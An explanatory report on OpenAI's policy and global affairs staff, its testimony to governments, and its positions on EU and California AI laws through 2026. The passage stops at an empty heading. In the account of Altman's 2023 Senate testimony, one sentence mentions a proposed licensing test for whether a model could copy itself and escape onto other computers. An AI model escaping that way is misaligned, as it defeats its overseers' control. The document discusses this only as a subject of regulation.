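# OpenAI's policy and global affairs organization and its leaders since 2016

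## Who has led OpenAI's policy work and how it is organized

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began its policy work in 2016 with one former journalist, Jack Clark. That work has grown into an organization called Global Affairs, with teams for Congress, the US states and foreign governments. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who became known for his work in the Clinton White House, leads it as chief global affairs officer. Anna Makanju, a lawyer and former national security official, held the job between Clark and Lehane.

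A policy head at an AI company deals with governments on the company's behalf. They follow bills and regulations that could affect the company, settle its position with other executives, argue for that position to legislators and officials, and warn colleagues of political trouble ahead. A job notice, OpenAI's *Head of U.S. State Policy and Partnerships* (2026), shows what the work is like a level or two down. The person hired would manage policy staff across several states, get to know governors, legislators and mayors, advise executives on political risk, and support the company's data center projects. OpenAI wanted at least 15 years of relevant experience. The word "campaign" appears throughout the notice, and the job looks closer to running political campaigns than to writing research papers.

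Much of this work is lobbying, or trying to persuade legislators or officials to make a particular decision, usually for pay. Many of the bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A recurring dispute is over federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Only Congress can enact preemption, and it has been slow to pass technology laws while the states have moved quickly. So AI companies care a good deal about whether preemption happens and what federal rules would come with it.

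### From nonprofit laboratory to large company

Thirteen people founded OpenAI in late 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. It had no commercial product until 2020, when it released the language model GPT-3 and then a paid interface that let other companies' software use its models (OpenAI, 2020). ChatGPT followed in November 2022. By September 2024 the company had more than 1,700 employees, 80 percent of whom had started after ChatGPT's release, according to a syndicated New York Times article, The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024). In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, put the number of employees at roughly 4,500.

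The nonprofit still exists as the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. In its announcements, the foundation calls the business OpenAI Group PBC. PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

The policy jobs changed along with the company. A laboratory with nothing to sell had few laws to comply with and few to oppose, and its policy person could spend most of his time explaining the technology. These are the main posts, with dates as close as the public record allows:

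| Person | Post at OpenAI | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | Strategy and communications director | In post April 2018 (joined 2016) |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | By June 2019 to about the end of 2020 |
| Miles Brundage | Policy research, later its head; then senior adviser for AGI readiness | 2018 to October 2024 |
| Anna Makanju | Head of public policy | From 2021 |
| Anna Makanju | Vice president of global affairs | By 2023 to August 2024 |
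| Anna Makanju | Vice president of global impact | August 2024 to spring 2026 |
| Jason Kwon | General counsel | 2021 to about mid-2023 |
| Jason Kwon | Chief strategy officer | Since about mid-2023 |
| Chris Lehane | Vice president of public works | By April 2024 |
| Chris Lehane | Vice president of global policy | From August 2024 |
| Chris Lehane | Chief global affairs officer | By May 2026 |
| Ann O'Leary | Vice president of global policy | Since January 2026 |
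| Dean Ball | Head of Strategic Futures | Since July 2026 |
| Jill Hazelbaker | Chief corporate affairs officer | From early December 2026 |

### Jack Clark and Anna Makanju

Clark had been a journalist, covering distributed systems (software that runs across many computers at once) for The Register and neural networks for Bloomberg. According to his biography at CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, he was the world's only reporter on either beat.

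He joined OpenAI in 2016. In April 2018 he was still strategy and communications director, with a focus on AI policy, according to a biography on file with the U.S. House of Representatives. He took part in fact-finding studies and events with the Army Cyber Institute and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. He had just joined a think tank's task force on AI and national security, and he helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field. His weekly newsletter, Import AI, had more than ten thousand readers. By June 2019, when he testified before a House committee, he was policy director.

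Clark left around the end of 2020. On 29 December OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". The project became Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief competitors. Clark's name is not in the announcement, but he is one of Anthropic's co-founders.

Makanju arrived in 2021 as head of public policy. Unlike Clark, she had a long career in government. According to Stanford Law School's profile *Anna Makanju*, she worked at international criminal courts and then at the Pentagon, where she became chief of staff for European and NATO policy. She was later Russia director at the National Security Council and advised then-Vice President Joe Biden on matters including the war in Ukraine. She moved into technology after the change of administration in 2017. At SpaceX she worked on widening access to its satellite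 internet service, and from 2018 she worked at Facebook on policies for election interference and content regulation.

Anna Makanju rose to vice president of global affairs at OpenAI and held that title by 2023, when she spoke at a conference. Her speaker page, the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*, describes her as leading the company's policy and engagement strategy. The date of her promotion is less clear. Agarwal (2024), in *Strategic Move*, credited her with three years as vice president by August 2024, which would leave no time for her earlier post at the company. That figure probably covers her whole time there.

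In August 2024 Makanju became vice president of global impact, responsible for making OpenAI's technology accessible to people around the world. A spokeswoman described the change as part of a restructuring of the global affairs team. Agarwal said Makanju would still work with Lehane on policy and remain a main contact for governments, so Makanju gave up the lead but kept some of the policy work.

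She left the company in 2026 for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees it. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, announced on 24 March in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that she would join in mid-April as Head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy (Taylor, 2026). The job is to help nonprofits and charities use AI, and Taylor's description of it does not mention legislation.

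### Chris Lehane

Lehane was a lawyer and spokesman in the Clinton White House. He had a reputation for digging up damaging facts about opponents, and his handling of crises earned him the nickname "master of disaster". He was then press secretary for Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign and co-founded a consultancy. From 2015 to 2021 (dates from the Aspen Security Forum's *Chris Lehane*), he led policy and communications at Airbnb, the home rental company, while it was fighting off regulation.

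Lehane then moved into cryptocurrency as chief strategy officer of Haun Ventures, a venture capital firm focused on crypto. He joined an advisory council at Coinbase, a crypto exchange, in 2023 and its board in 2024, and he has held the board seat alongside his job at OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group openly hostile to him, says he played a leading part in bringing Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, into federal elections. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

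Chris Lehane was OpenAI's vice president of public works by April 2024, when he gave the interview reported in Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"* (2024). The watchdog's date for his official start, August 2024, is therefore too late. By the time of the interview, he had consulted for OpenAI for about a year. When the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Lehane helped him return to the post within days.

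Lehane, a political strategist, explained his "public works" title by analogy with the New Deal. He said AI would be infrastructure, and his job was to show schools, hospitals and scientists what it could do for them. He told Axios that he would work with "the next circle of stakeholders" beyond elected officials. Makanju still led the company's work with policymakers.

That division lasted about four months. On 30 August 2024 OpenAI told its employees that Lehane would be head of global policy. Tanna's *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* gave his formal title as vice president of global policy and listed him as a member of the executive team. Lehane was still head of global policy in late October, when Semafor interviewed him for *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election* (2024). By May 2026, when he spoke to Axios (2026) at OpenAI's new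 Washington office, he was chief global affairs officer. The change most likely came before January 2026, because OpenAI gave his old title to someone else that month.

### Policy work outside the line: Miles Brundage and Jason Kwon

Brundage did policy research rather than government relations. Unlike a lobbyist, who seeks votes for the company's position, a policy researcher asks what rules and preparations advanced AI calls for and may conclude that the company itself falls short. He joined OpenAI in 2018, became head of policy research and was later senior adviser for AGI readiness. His colleagues' work included tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to govern AI systems that act on their own. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described the team as concerned with policies for society at large as well as for the company.

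On 23 October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI broke up the AGI readiness team. According to Quartz, the team's economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the others moved to various teams. Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit for research on AI policy. He said he was leaving partly to have more freedom to publish, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*.

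His farewell also drew attention for its statement that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. His qualifications suggest that he was not resigning in protest. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute the statement, and he distinguished being ready now from being on course to be ready in time, though he thought the remaining gaps were large. A colleague who had worked closely with him was less equivocal when she left soon afterwards, giving the end of the team as one of her reasons.

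Kwon has had a longer and less visible influence. He was a software engineer and product manager before he went into law, and then worked for the venture firm Khosla Ventures and as general counsel of Y Combinator's fund for maturing start-ups. He became OpenAI's general counsel in 2021 and held the post through the launch of ChatGPT. Legal Dive reported his promotion to chief strategy officer, with his deputy Che Chang as successor, just after a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI came to light, which puts the change in about the summer of 2023.

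Kwon is still chief strategy officer, but two conference biographies from 2026 differ on what the job covers. Stanford Law School's *Jason Kwon* lists policy, legal, risk, social impact research, human resources and international work. GASA's *Jason Kwon* lists marketing and communications instead of human resources. Since both include policy, Lehane's organization appears to be under Kwon, although neither biography mentions Lehane. Kwon also signed OpenAI's 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

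### The structure in December 2026

Several senior people now work with Lehane. Ann O'Leary became vice president of global policy in January 2026. She had been chief of staff to California governor Gavin Newsom and a leading policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). She came from the law firm Jenner & Block, which had OpenAI as a client and described her OpenAI role as newly created. Lehane had held the same title in 2024, so the change was presumably that global policy now had its own head, below the head of global affairs.

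Matt Rimkunas handles federal affairs. The head of state policy reports to a head of policy and partnerships for the US and Canada, according to the January job notice. In September 2026 OpenAI added three people to its state work, according to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026). Jessica Schumer covers the Northeast. She ran Amazon's public policy work in New York, was chief of staff at the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, and is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who came from Meta and had worked for the Republican speaker of the Georgia House, covers the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who has more than twenty years of experience in cybersecurity and public policy, leads the work on state cyber defense.

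The hires fit the strategy that Lehane calls "reverse federalism," which is to get large states to adopt similar AI rules that together create a de facto national standard. Curi described it as a way around Congress's inability to pass technology laws. The strategy requires people with connections in both parties and in many state capitals.

Some policy work sits outside Global Affairs. On 6 July 2026 Dean Ball, a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was due to start as head of a small new team, Strategic Futures. He reports to Kwon, as also reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). *That Untravell'd World*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the team's brief, which covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society. The team works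 on proposals for legislation and on how OpenAI governs itself. Ball wrote that he would work with the policy staff of Global Affairs and those of a separate National Security team.

Brundage's team used to do part of this work, and Brundage left because he wanted to publish more freely. Ball made independence a condition of joining. OpenAI has no right to approve what he writes in his newsletter, on his X account or in his forthcoming book, and he may disagree with the company in public. He accepted limits concerning litigation, future products and other confidential plans. Kwon seemed comfortable with the arrangement, and said in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that "we won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing." These terms apply to Ball himself, and his announcement includes no similar promise for the people he hires.

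On 2 November 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization.

The leadership of communications has also changed. Hannah Wong, who came from Apple in 2021, became OpenAI's first chief communications officer in August 2024 and reported to Altman, according to Axios' *OpenAI names Hannah Wong as chief communications officer* (2024). She left in January 2026, and Lehane ran her team as well as his own for about ten months. OpenAI offered the job to Jill Hazelbaker, a senior Uber executive, in the spring. She turned it down, then accepted in November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (2026).

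Hazelbaker's title is chief corporate affairs officer, and her start date is in early December. Her post is broader than Wong's was. *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’: Jill Hazelbaker joins OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) lists its responsibilities as communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media, partnerships and work to build public trust. Lehane keeps global affairs, but his state and federal staff also handle partnerships, so the two organizations may need to work out how to divide that work. Hazelbaker reports to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president and a large political donor, who reports to Altman.

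## Testimony and talks with governments

OpenAI's first dealings with Washington did not require the regional staff it has today. At congressional hearings, Jack Clark explained how the technology worked and made fairly modest requests, mostly for research money and better information about AI. He did not ask for licensing, which would require developers to get a government permit before building or releasing certain models. Sam Altman asked for it in 2023, but in 2025 he argued against something very similar.

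### What Clark asked for in 2018

On 18 April 2018 Clark testified to a House Oversight subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he asked officials to help AI researchers and companies agree on ethical norms. He wrote that legislators could later use the agreed practices as templates for law, and that the country might avoid "reactive regulation".

Clark thought the usual controls would not work on AI because the software that finds tumors in X-rays can also help someone track a person, it runs on ordinary computers, and people all over the world develop it. He therefore wanted developers to think carefully before releasing anything that others could easily use to cause harm. As evidence that norms work, he cited research on biased AI systems, which had usually led the operators to change them without any binding law. This is decent evidence about companies with reputations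 to protect, but weaker evidence about small or anonymous developers, who by his own account could build much the same things.

Clark also asked the government to fund more PhD places, including for foreign students. The University of California at Berkeley had admitted 13 of 474 applicants for AI doctorates in 2011 and 46 of 2,229 in 2018, so places had grown more slowly than demand. He wanted the government to spend more on retraining workers and to measure AI progress itself. Companies developing self-driving cars, for example, kept their performance figures secret, so outsiders could not tell how fast the cars were improving. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, might lead the measurement work.

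Much of the argument about norms came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report that Clark had helped write two months earlier. It surveyed how people might use AI over the next five years or so to attack computer systems, physical targets or political life. Three of its 26 authors were from OpenAI, and Clark was third in a list ordered by contribution. Miles Brundage, the first author, was still at Oxford and joined OpenAI later.

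Brundage and colleagues urged researchers to take possible misuse into account when choosing what to work on, and to warn the relevant people when they could foresee harm. They also listed ideas that needed more study, such as assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, or keeping a system in one place and licensing access to it, which is roughly how OpenAI later sold GPT-3.

### The GPT-2 release

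Within a year, OpenAI tried assessing risk before publication. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Clark and Brundage wrote with the model's developers, explained that OpenAI would withhold the full model because it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI instead released a version about 8 percent of the size.

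The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In the announcement, it also asked governments to track the capabilities and spread of AI more systematically, repeating Clark's request from the year before.

In May OpenAI turned the decision into a "staged release". It published a somewhat larger version that month, one about half the full size in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile it gave selected research groups private access to the larger versions to study the risks.

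People in AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, while many machine learning researchers did not, according to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*. Some complained that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, thought the concern about fake text might well be sincere, but in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019) he described GPT-2 as mainstream work that any of dozens of laboratories could have produced within a month or two. If so, withholding the model achieved very little, and the press coverage was out of proportion.

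Other critics thought the policy did damage. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued that secrecy makes sense for technologies that destroy things but not for those that deceive people, because deception works less well once the public knows about it. Photoshop had not ruined society, he wrote, because everyone knows that photographs can be fake. He also worried that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and stop sharing code, which would make results harder to check. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated the model, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed defenders down, because models like it were then the best tools for detecting text it had written.

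Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, someone had to create them. This defense of GPT-2's staged release did not depend on the model being very dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

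The findings OpenAI published in November can support either side. OpenAI reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda, so misuse was possible, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of it happening. Since several people had reproduced the model in whole or in part by then, the critics were probably right about the danger of GPT-2 itself, though that does not settle whether the rehearsal was worthwhile.

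In a 2025 safety post, OpenAI moved toward the critics by suggesting that its fears about GPT-2 had been excessive. Brundage, who had left by then, accused the company of rewriting history, as Fortune (2025) reported. Clark had grown more cautious about regulation. In an essay written after he moved to Anthropic, which *GPT2 five years on* quotes, he warned that proposals built around risk tend to give regulators a great deal of power, and that governments are slow to give power back.

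### Clark's two hearings in June 2019

Clark told Congress about the GPT-2 experiment while it was still under way. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), prepared for a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes on 13 June, presents staged release and private research partnerships as prototypes of new norms. Deepfakes are convincing fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. Clark expected the problem to get worse and did not think any single technical fix would last.

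He wanted the government to develop shared measures of how good fake media had become, pay for public education about AI, and keep funding research on detection. He also suggested steps for social media companies, such as putting a visible label on any video of unknown origin. He suspected that large-scale regulation would be worth considering later, but thought officials first needed to know more about the technology, because it was moving faster than they could respond.

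Thirteen days later he testified to the House Science Committee about the effects of AI on society. In his written testimony, also titled *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019), he asked for the equivalent of a publicly funded weather forecasting service for AI, with the government continuously testing AI systems on the market for harmful failures. The government might use a "bias test suite", a collection of datasets that would show whether a system worked equally well for different groups of people. NIST could build the suite for companies and universities to use. Clark also asked federal agencies to disclose more about the AI systems they bought.

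Another witness, Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told the committee that the tech industry had in effect regulated itself for two decades and that this had to end. According to the official record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she called for penalties for companies that could not back up what they advertised. Clark agreed that industry's own data was biased, but he wanted the government to collect better data. His proposals carried no penalties, so companies could easily accept them.

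In a footnote to his written testimony, Clark explained that he could speak freely because OpenAI sold no commercial products and so had no business for regulators to affect. OpenAI began selling commercial products a year later.

Congress later required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. Clark had praised an earlier bill with a similar name that would have increased NIST's funding, but crediting him with the law would overstate his influence. He was one of many people asking Congress to expand NIST's role, and Congress already seemed inclined to do so. Representative Jim Baird said at the opening of the June hearing that the committee would work on AI legislation over the next few months, and the White House had already told NIST to plan technical standards.

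### Altman's meetings with leaders in 2023

After ChatGPT's release, Altman became OpenAI's main witness and envoy, and Anna Makanju ran the policy staff that supported him. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, describes her as pivotal in turning him from a start-up favorite into the AI industry's ambassador. The profile is flattering and gives no detail about particular meetings, so it is weak evidence of how the two divided the work.

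In early May 2023 OpenAI discussed AI with President Biden, Vice President Harris and senior White House officials. Altman spent much of May and June traveling through Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The leaders he met included Emmanuel Macron of France, Rishi Sunak of Britain, Pedro Sánchez of Spain and Narendra Modi of India. During the tour, he and two other OpenAI founders publicly proposed an international body for the most powerful future AI systems, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The leaders' offices published little about what Altman asked for in private, so the tour shows that OpenAI had access to governments but not how much it influenced them.

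### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023, Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability. He wrote that companies should have to test such models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Under his proposals, a broad group of experts would keep the standards up to date, and governments would look for ways to apply licensing worldwide.

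Altman was blunter in person. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would make, Altman said he would create a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses. The agency would require models to pass specific safety tests before release, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

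The proposal had limits that later accounts often leave out. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licenses as the field approached artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the law should not hold back small companies, individual researchers or open-source projects. He said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing used to train a model, but he preferred one based on what the model could do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents.

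At the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the models themselves, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. The law firm Pillsbury listed the Republican senator Lindsey Graham and the Democratic senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of an agency, but Congress did not create one.

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow Europe toward a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

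Press reports called this a reversal, and Altman did reverse his position on the central point. In 2023 he wanted the government to decide whether a developer could release its most capable models, but in 2025 he opposed government approval before release. The two answers are not exact opposites, because Cruz had asked a leading question about a broad European-style system and Altman's 2023 plan covered only models above a threshold. Still, a license to release a model is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not defend a narrower version.

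He also cannot easily argue that the threshold was still far away. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, though these are a lesser danger than the new biological agents he had mentioned to Ossoff.

Altman still accepted that AI needed some rules and still wanted the United States to lead in the technology. He explained the change in his position by saying that he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he learned more about how the world works. Critics thought OpenAI simply had far more to lose from regulation by then. Clark's 2019 footnote lends that some support, since he said that an organization with no products was free to be blunt. At the hearing, Altman also warned against 50 different sets of state rules, a complaint OpenAI had already made to the White House that March.

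### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

OpenAI was asking for lighter regulation in Europe well before Altman's first Senate hearing. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use. For example, a system for screening job applicants would count as high-risk, and its provider would have to document it, manage its risks and allow for human oversight. Sorting by use did not suit a model like GPT-3 well, because customers could use it for almost anything. In 2022 EU governments considered extending the high-risk duties to such general-purpose systems.

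In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine obtained the paper and published it in June 2023, accusing OpenAI of lobbying to water down the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring the world asking for regulation. OpenAI replied that European policymakers had asked for its views.

The paper does not directly contradict the Senate testimony, because Altman told the senators that he did not want licenses for the models of the day, and GPT-3 was already an old one. But OpenAI was asking for relief from a law that legislators were writing and for strict rules in one that nobody had yet drafted.

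In London on 24 May 2023, Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. European politicians objected, and on 26 May he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave.

The final AI Act came into force in August 2024. It does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which is what OpenAI had asked for, but it does require the companies that make them to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Altman had told Ossoff that this kind of limit would be the easiest to set.

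OpenAI got the classification it wanted, but its paper is a poor explanation for this outcome. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same treatment of general-purpose systems, and late in the negotiations France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on the underlying models, partly to protect European start-ups. The public record does not show how much influence OpenAI had compared with these companies and governments.

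The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The month before, the Commission had published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply. OpenAI announced the next day that it intended to sign. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the law. Signing gave OpenAI some legal certainty about duties it would have had to meet anyway, and the company soon cited the Code in a letter to California's governor.

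OpenAI's European agenda has since been largely economic. In January 2026 it published a second version of its *EU Economic Blueprint*, which was mainly about getting more European workers and businesses to use AI. It announced training for small firms at the same time.

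## OpenAI's positions on state and federal AI laws

OpenAI opposed California's first major AI safety bill in 2024. It then asked the federal government to protect AI companies from state rules, and when that failed, it turned to shaping the state rules instead. By the autumn of 2026, it wanted California to strengthen the law that had followed the 2024 bill and Congress to impose mandatory safety rules nationwide.

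### SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 they would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill let the state attorney general sue developers and protected employees who reported dangers.

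OpenAI (2024) opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter of 21 August to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener. Jason Kwon, who signed the letter, wrote that OpenAI shared the goal of safe development but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. His main reason was national security. He argued that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China, and that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He left narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states.

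Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). He pointed out that Kwon had not criticized any provision of the bill. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, and noted that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He also argued that leaving California would not exempt a company from the bill, because it covered anyone doing business there.

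Wiener was nearly right about the letter. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a new state board, but he identified no duty that developers would find unworkable, so he gave legislators little to amend.

Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), made a similar complaint in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, telling California's leaders that the company's objections did not "seem in good faith". They wrote that OpenAI had already promised the White House most of what the bill required, and that Congress could still override a state law if it passed a better one. Kwon had cited federal bills that OpenAI endorsed, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. Saunders and Kokotajlo answered that the federal efforts he cited would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a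 company from releasing a dangerous product. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

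Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, as OpenAI had wanted, but mostly for reasons that Kwon had not given (Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California should stay out of the subject, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

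### The preemption request of March 2025

The following March, OpenAI sent a proposal to the new Trump administration, which was collecting suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Under the proposal, developers would voluntarily let the federal government examine their models in return for protection from state rules on frontier model security. Chris Lehane suggested the US AI Safety Institute as the main point of contact. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), he said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than federal review.

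*OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) cited a think tank's count of 741 AI bills pending in state legislatures at the time. Some of these bills overlapped, so the worry about conflicting requirements had a basis. But Kwon had asked for federal regulation in place of state regulation, and the new plan contained no federal rules, only a voluntary program. The institute was also an odd choice to replace state oversight because, as Meyer noted, the administration had just cut the institute's staff heavily.

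OpenAI acknowledged that preemption would take an act of Congress. The House included a broader version, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, in its 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. Unlike OpenAI's plan, the moratorium did not require companies to submit to testing in return, so the vote does not directly show how senators would have received OpenAI's version. After the vote, California could continue writing its next bill without a federal ban.

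### SB 53 and the letter to Newsom

That bill, SB 53, was also by Wiener and relied mainly on disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described it as much narrower than SB 1047. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The bill did not set any particular safety standard.

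Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, signing as chief global affairs officer. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI and had announced that it would sign the Code.

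Lehane did not mention SB 53 by name, but his proposal would have made much of it optional for OpenAI. The EU Code has its own safety requirements, but Lehane set no minimum content for a federal agreement. A company could apparently have met California's requirements by agreeing to some federal testing, without publishing a framework or reporting incidents to the state. The Decoder reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, accused OpenAI of trying to "gut" the bill. Judging by the letter's text, that word is harsh but not unfair.

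Legislators did not adopt Lehane's proposal in that form, but they weakened the bill in other ways before passing it. According to the committee, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited reporting for some types of incidents to cases that caused actual harm. The committee attributed these changes to opposition concerns in general, not to OpenAI.

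Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. OpenAI, which had not endorsed it, was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government, according to Fortune (2025).

Accounts differ on what OpenAI had done before then. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company had lobbied against SB 53. Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* cites Politico's reporting that OpenAI did not publicly oppose the bill. The committee's lists of registered supporters and opponents include Anthropic as a supporter but do not include OpenAI. Most likely, OpenAI worked to reduce what the bill would require of it without formally opposing it. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53, but this is true only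 of the period after Newsom signed it.

Calvin also objected to a subpoena he received from OpenAI during its litigation with Elon Musk. OpenAI was looking for links between Encode and Musk, and it demanded Calvin's communications about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode or had anything to do with the bill, and he called the subpoena intimidation in a series of posts (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

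### Reverse federalism in California, New York and Illinois

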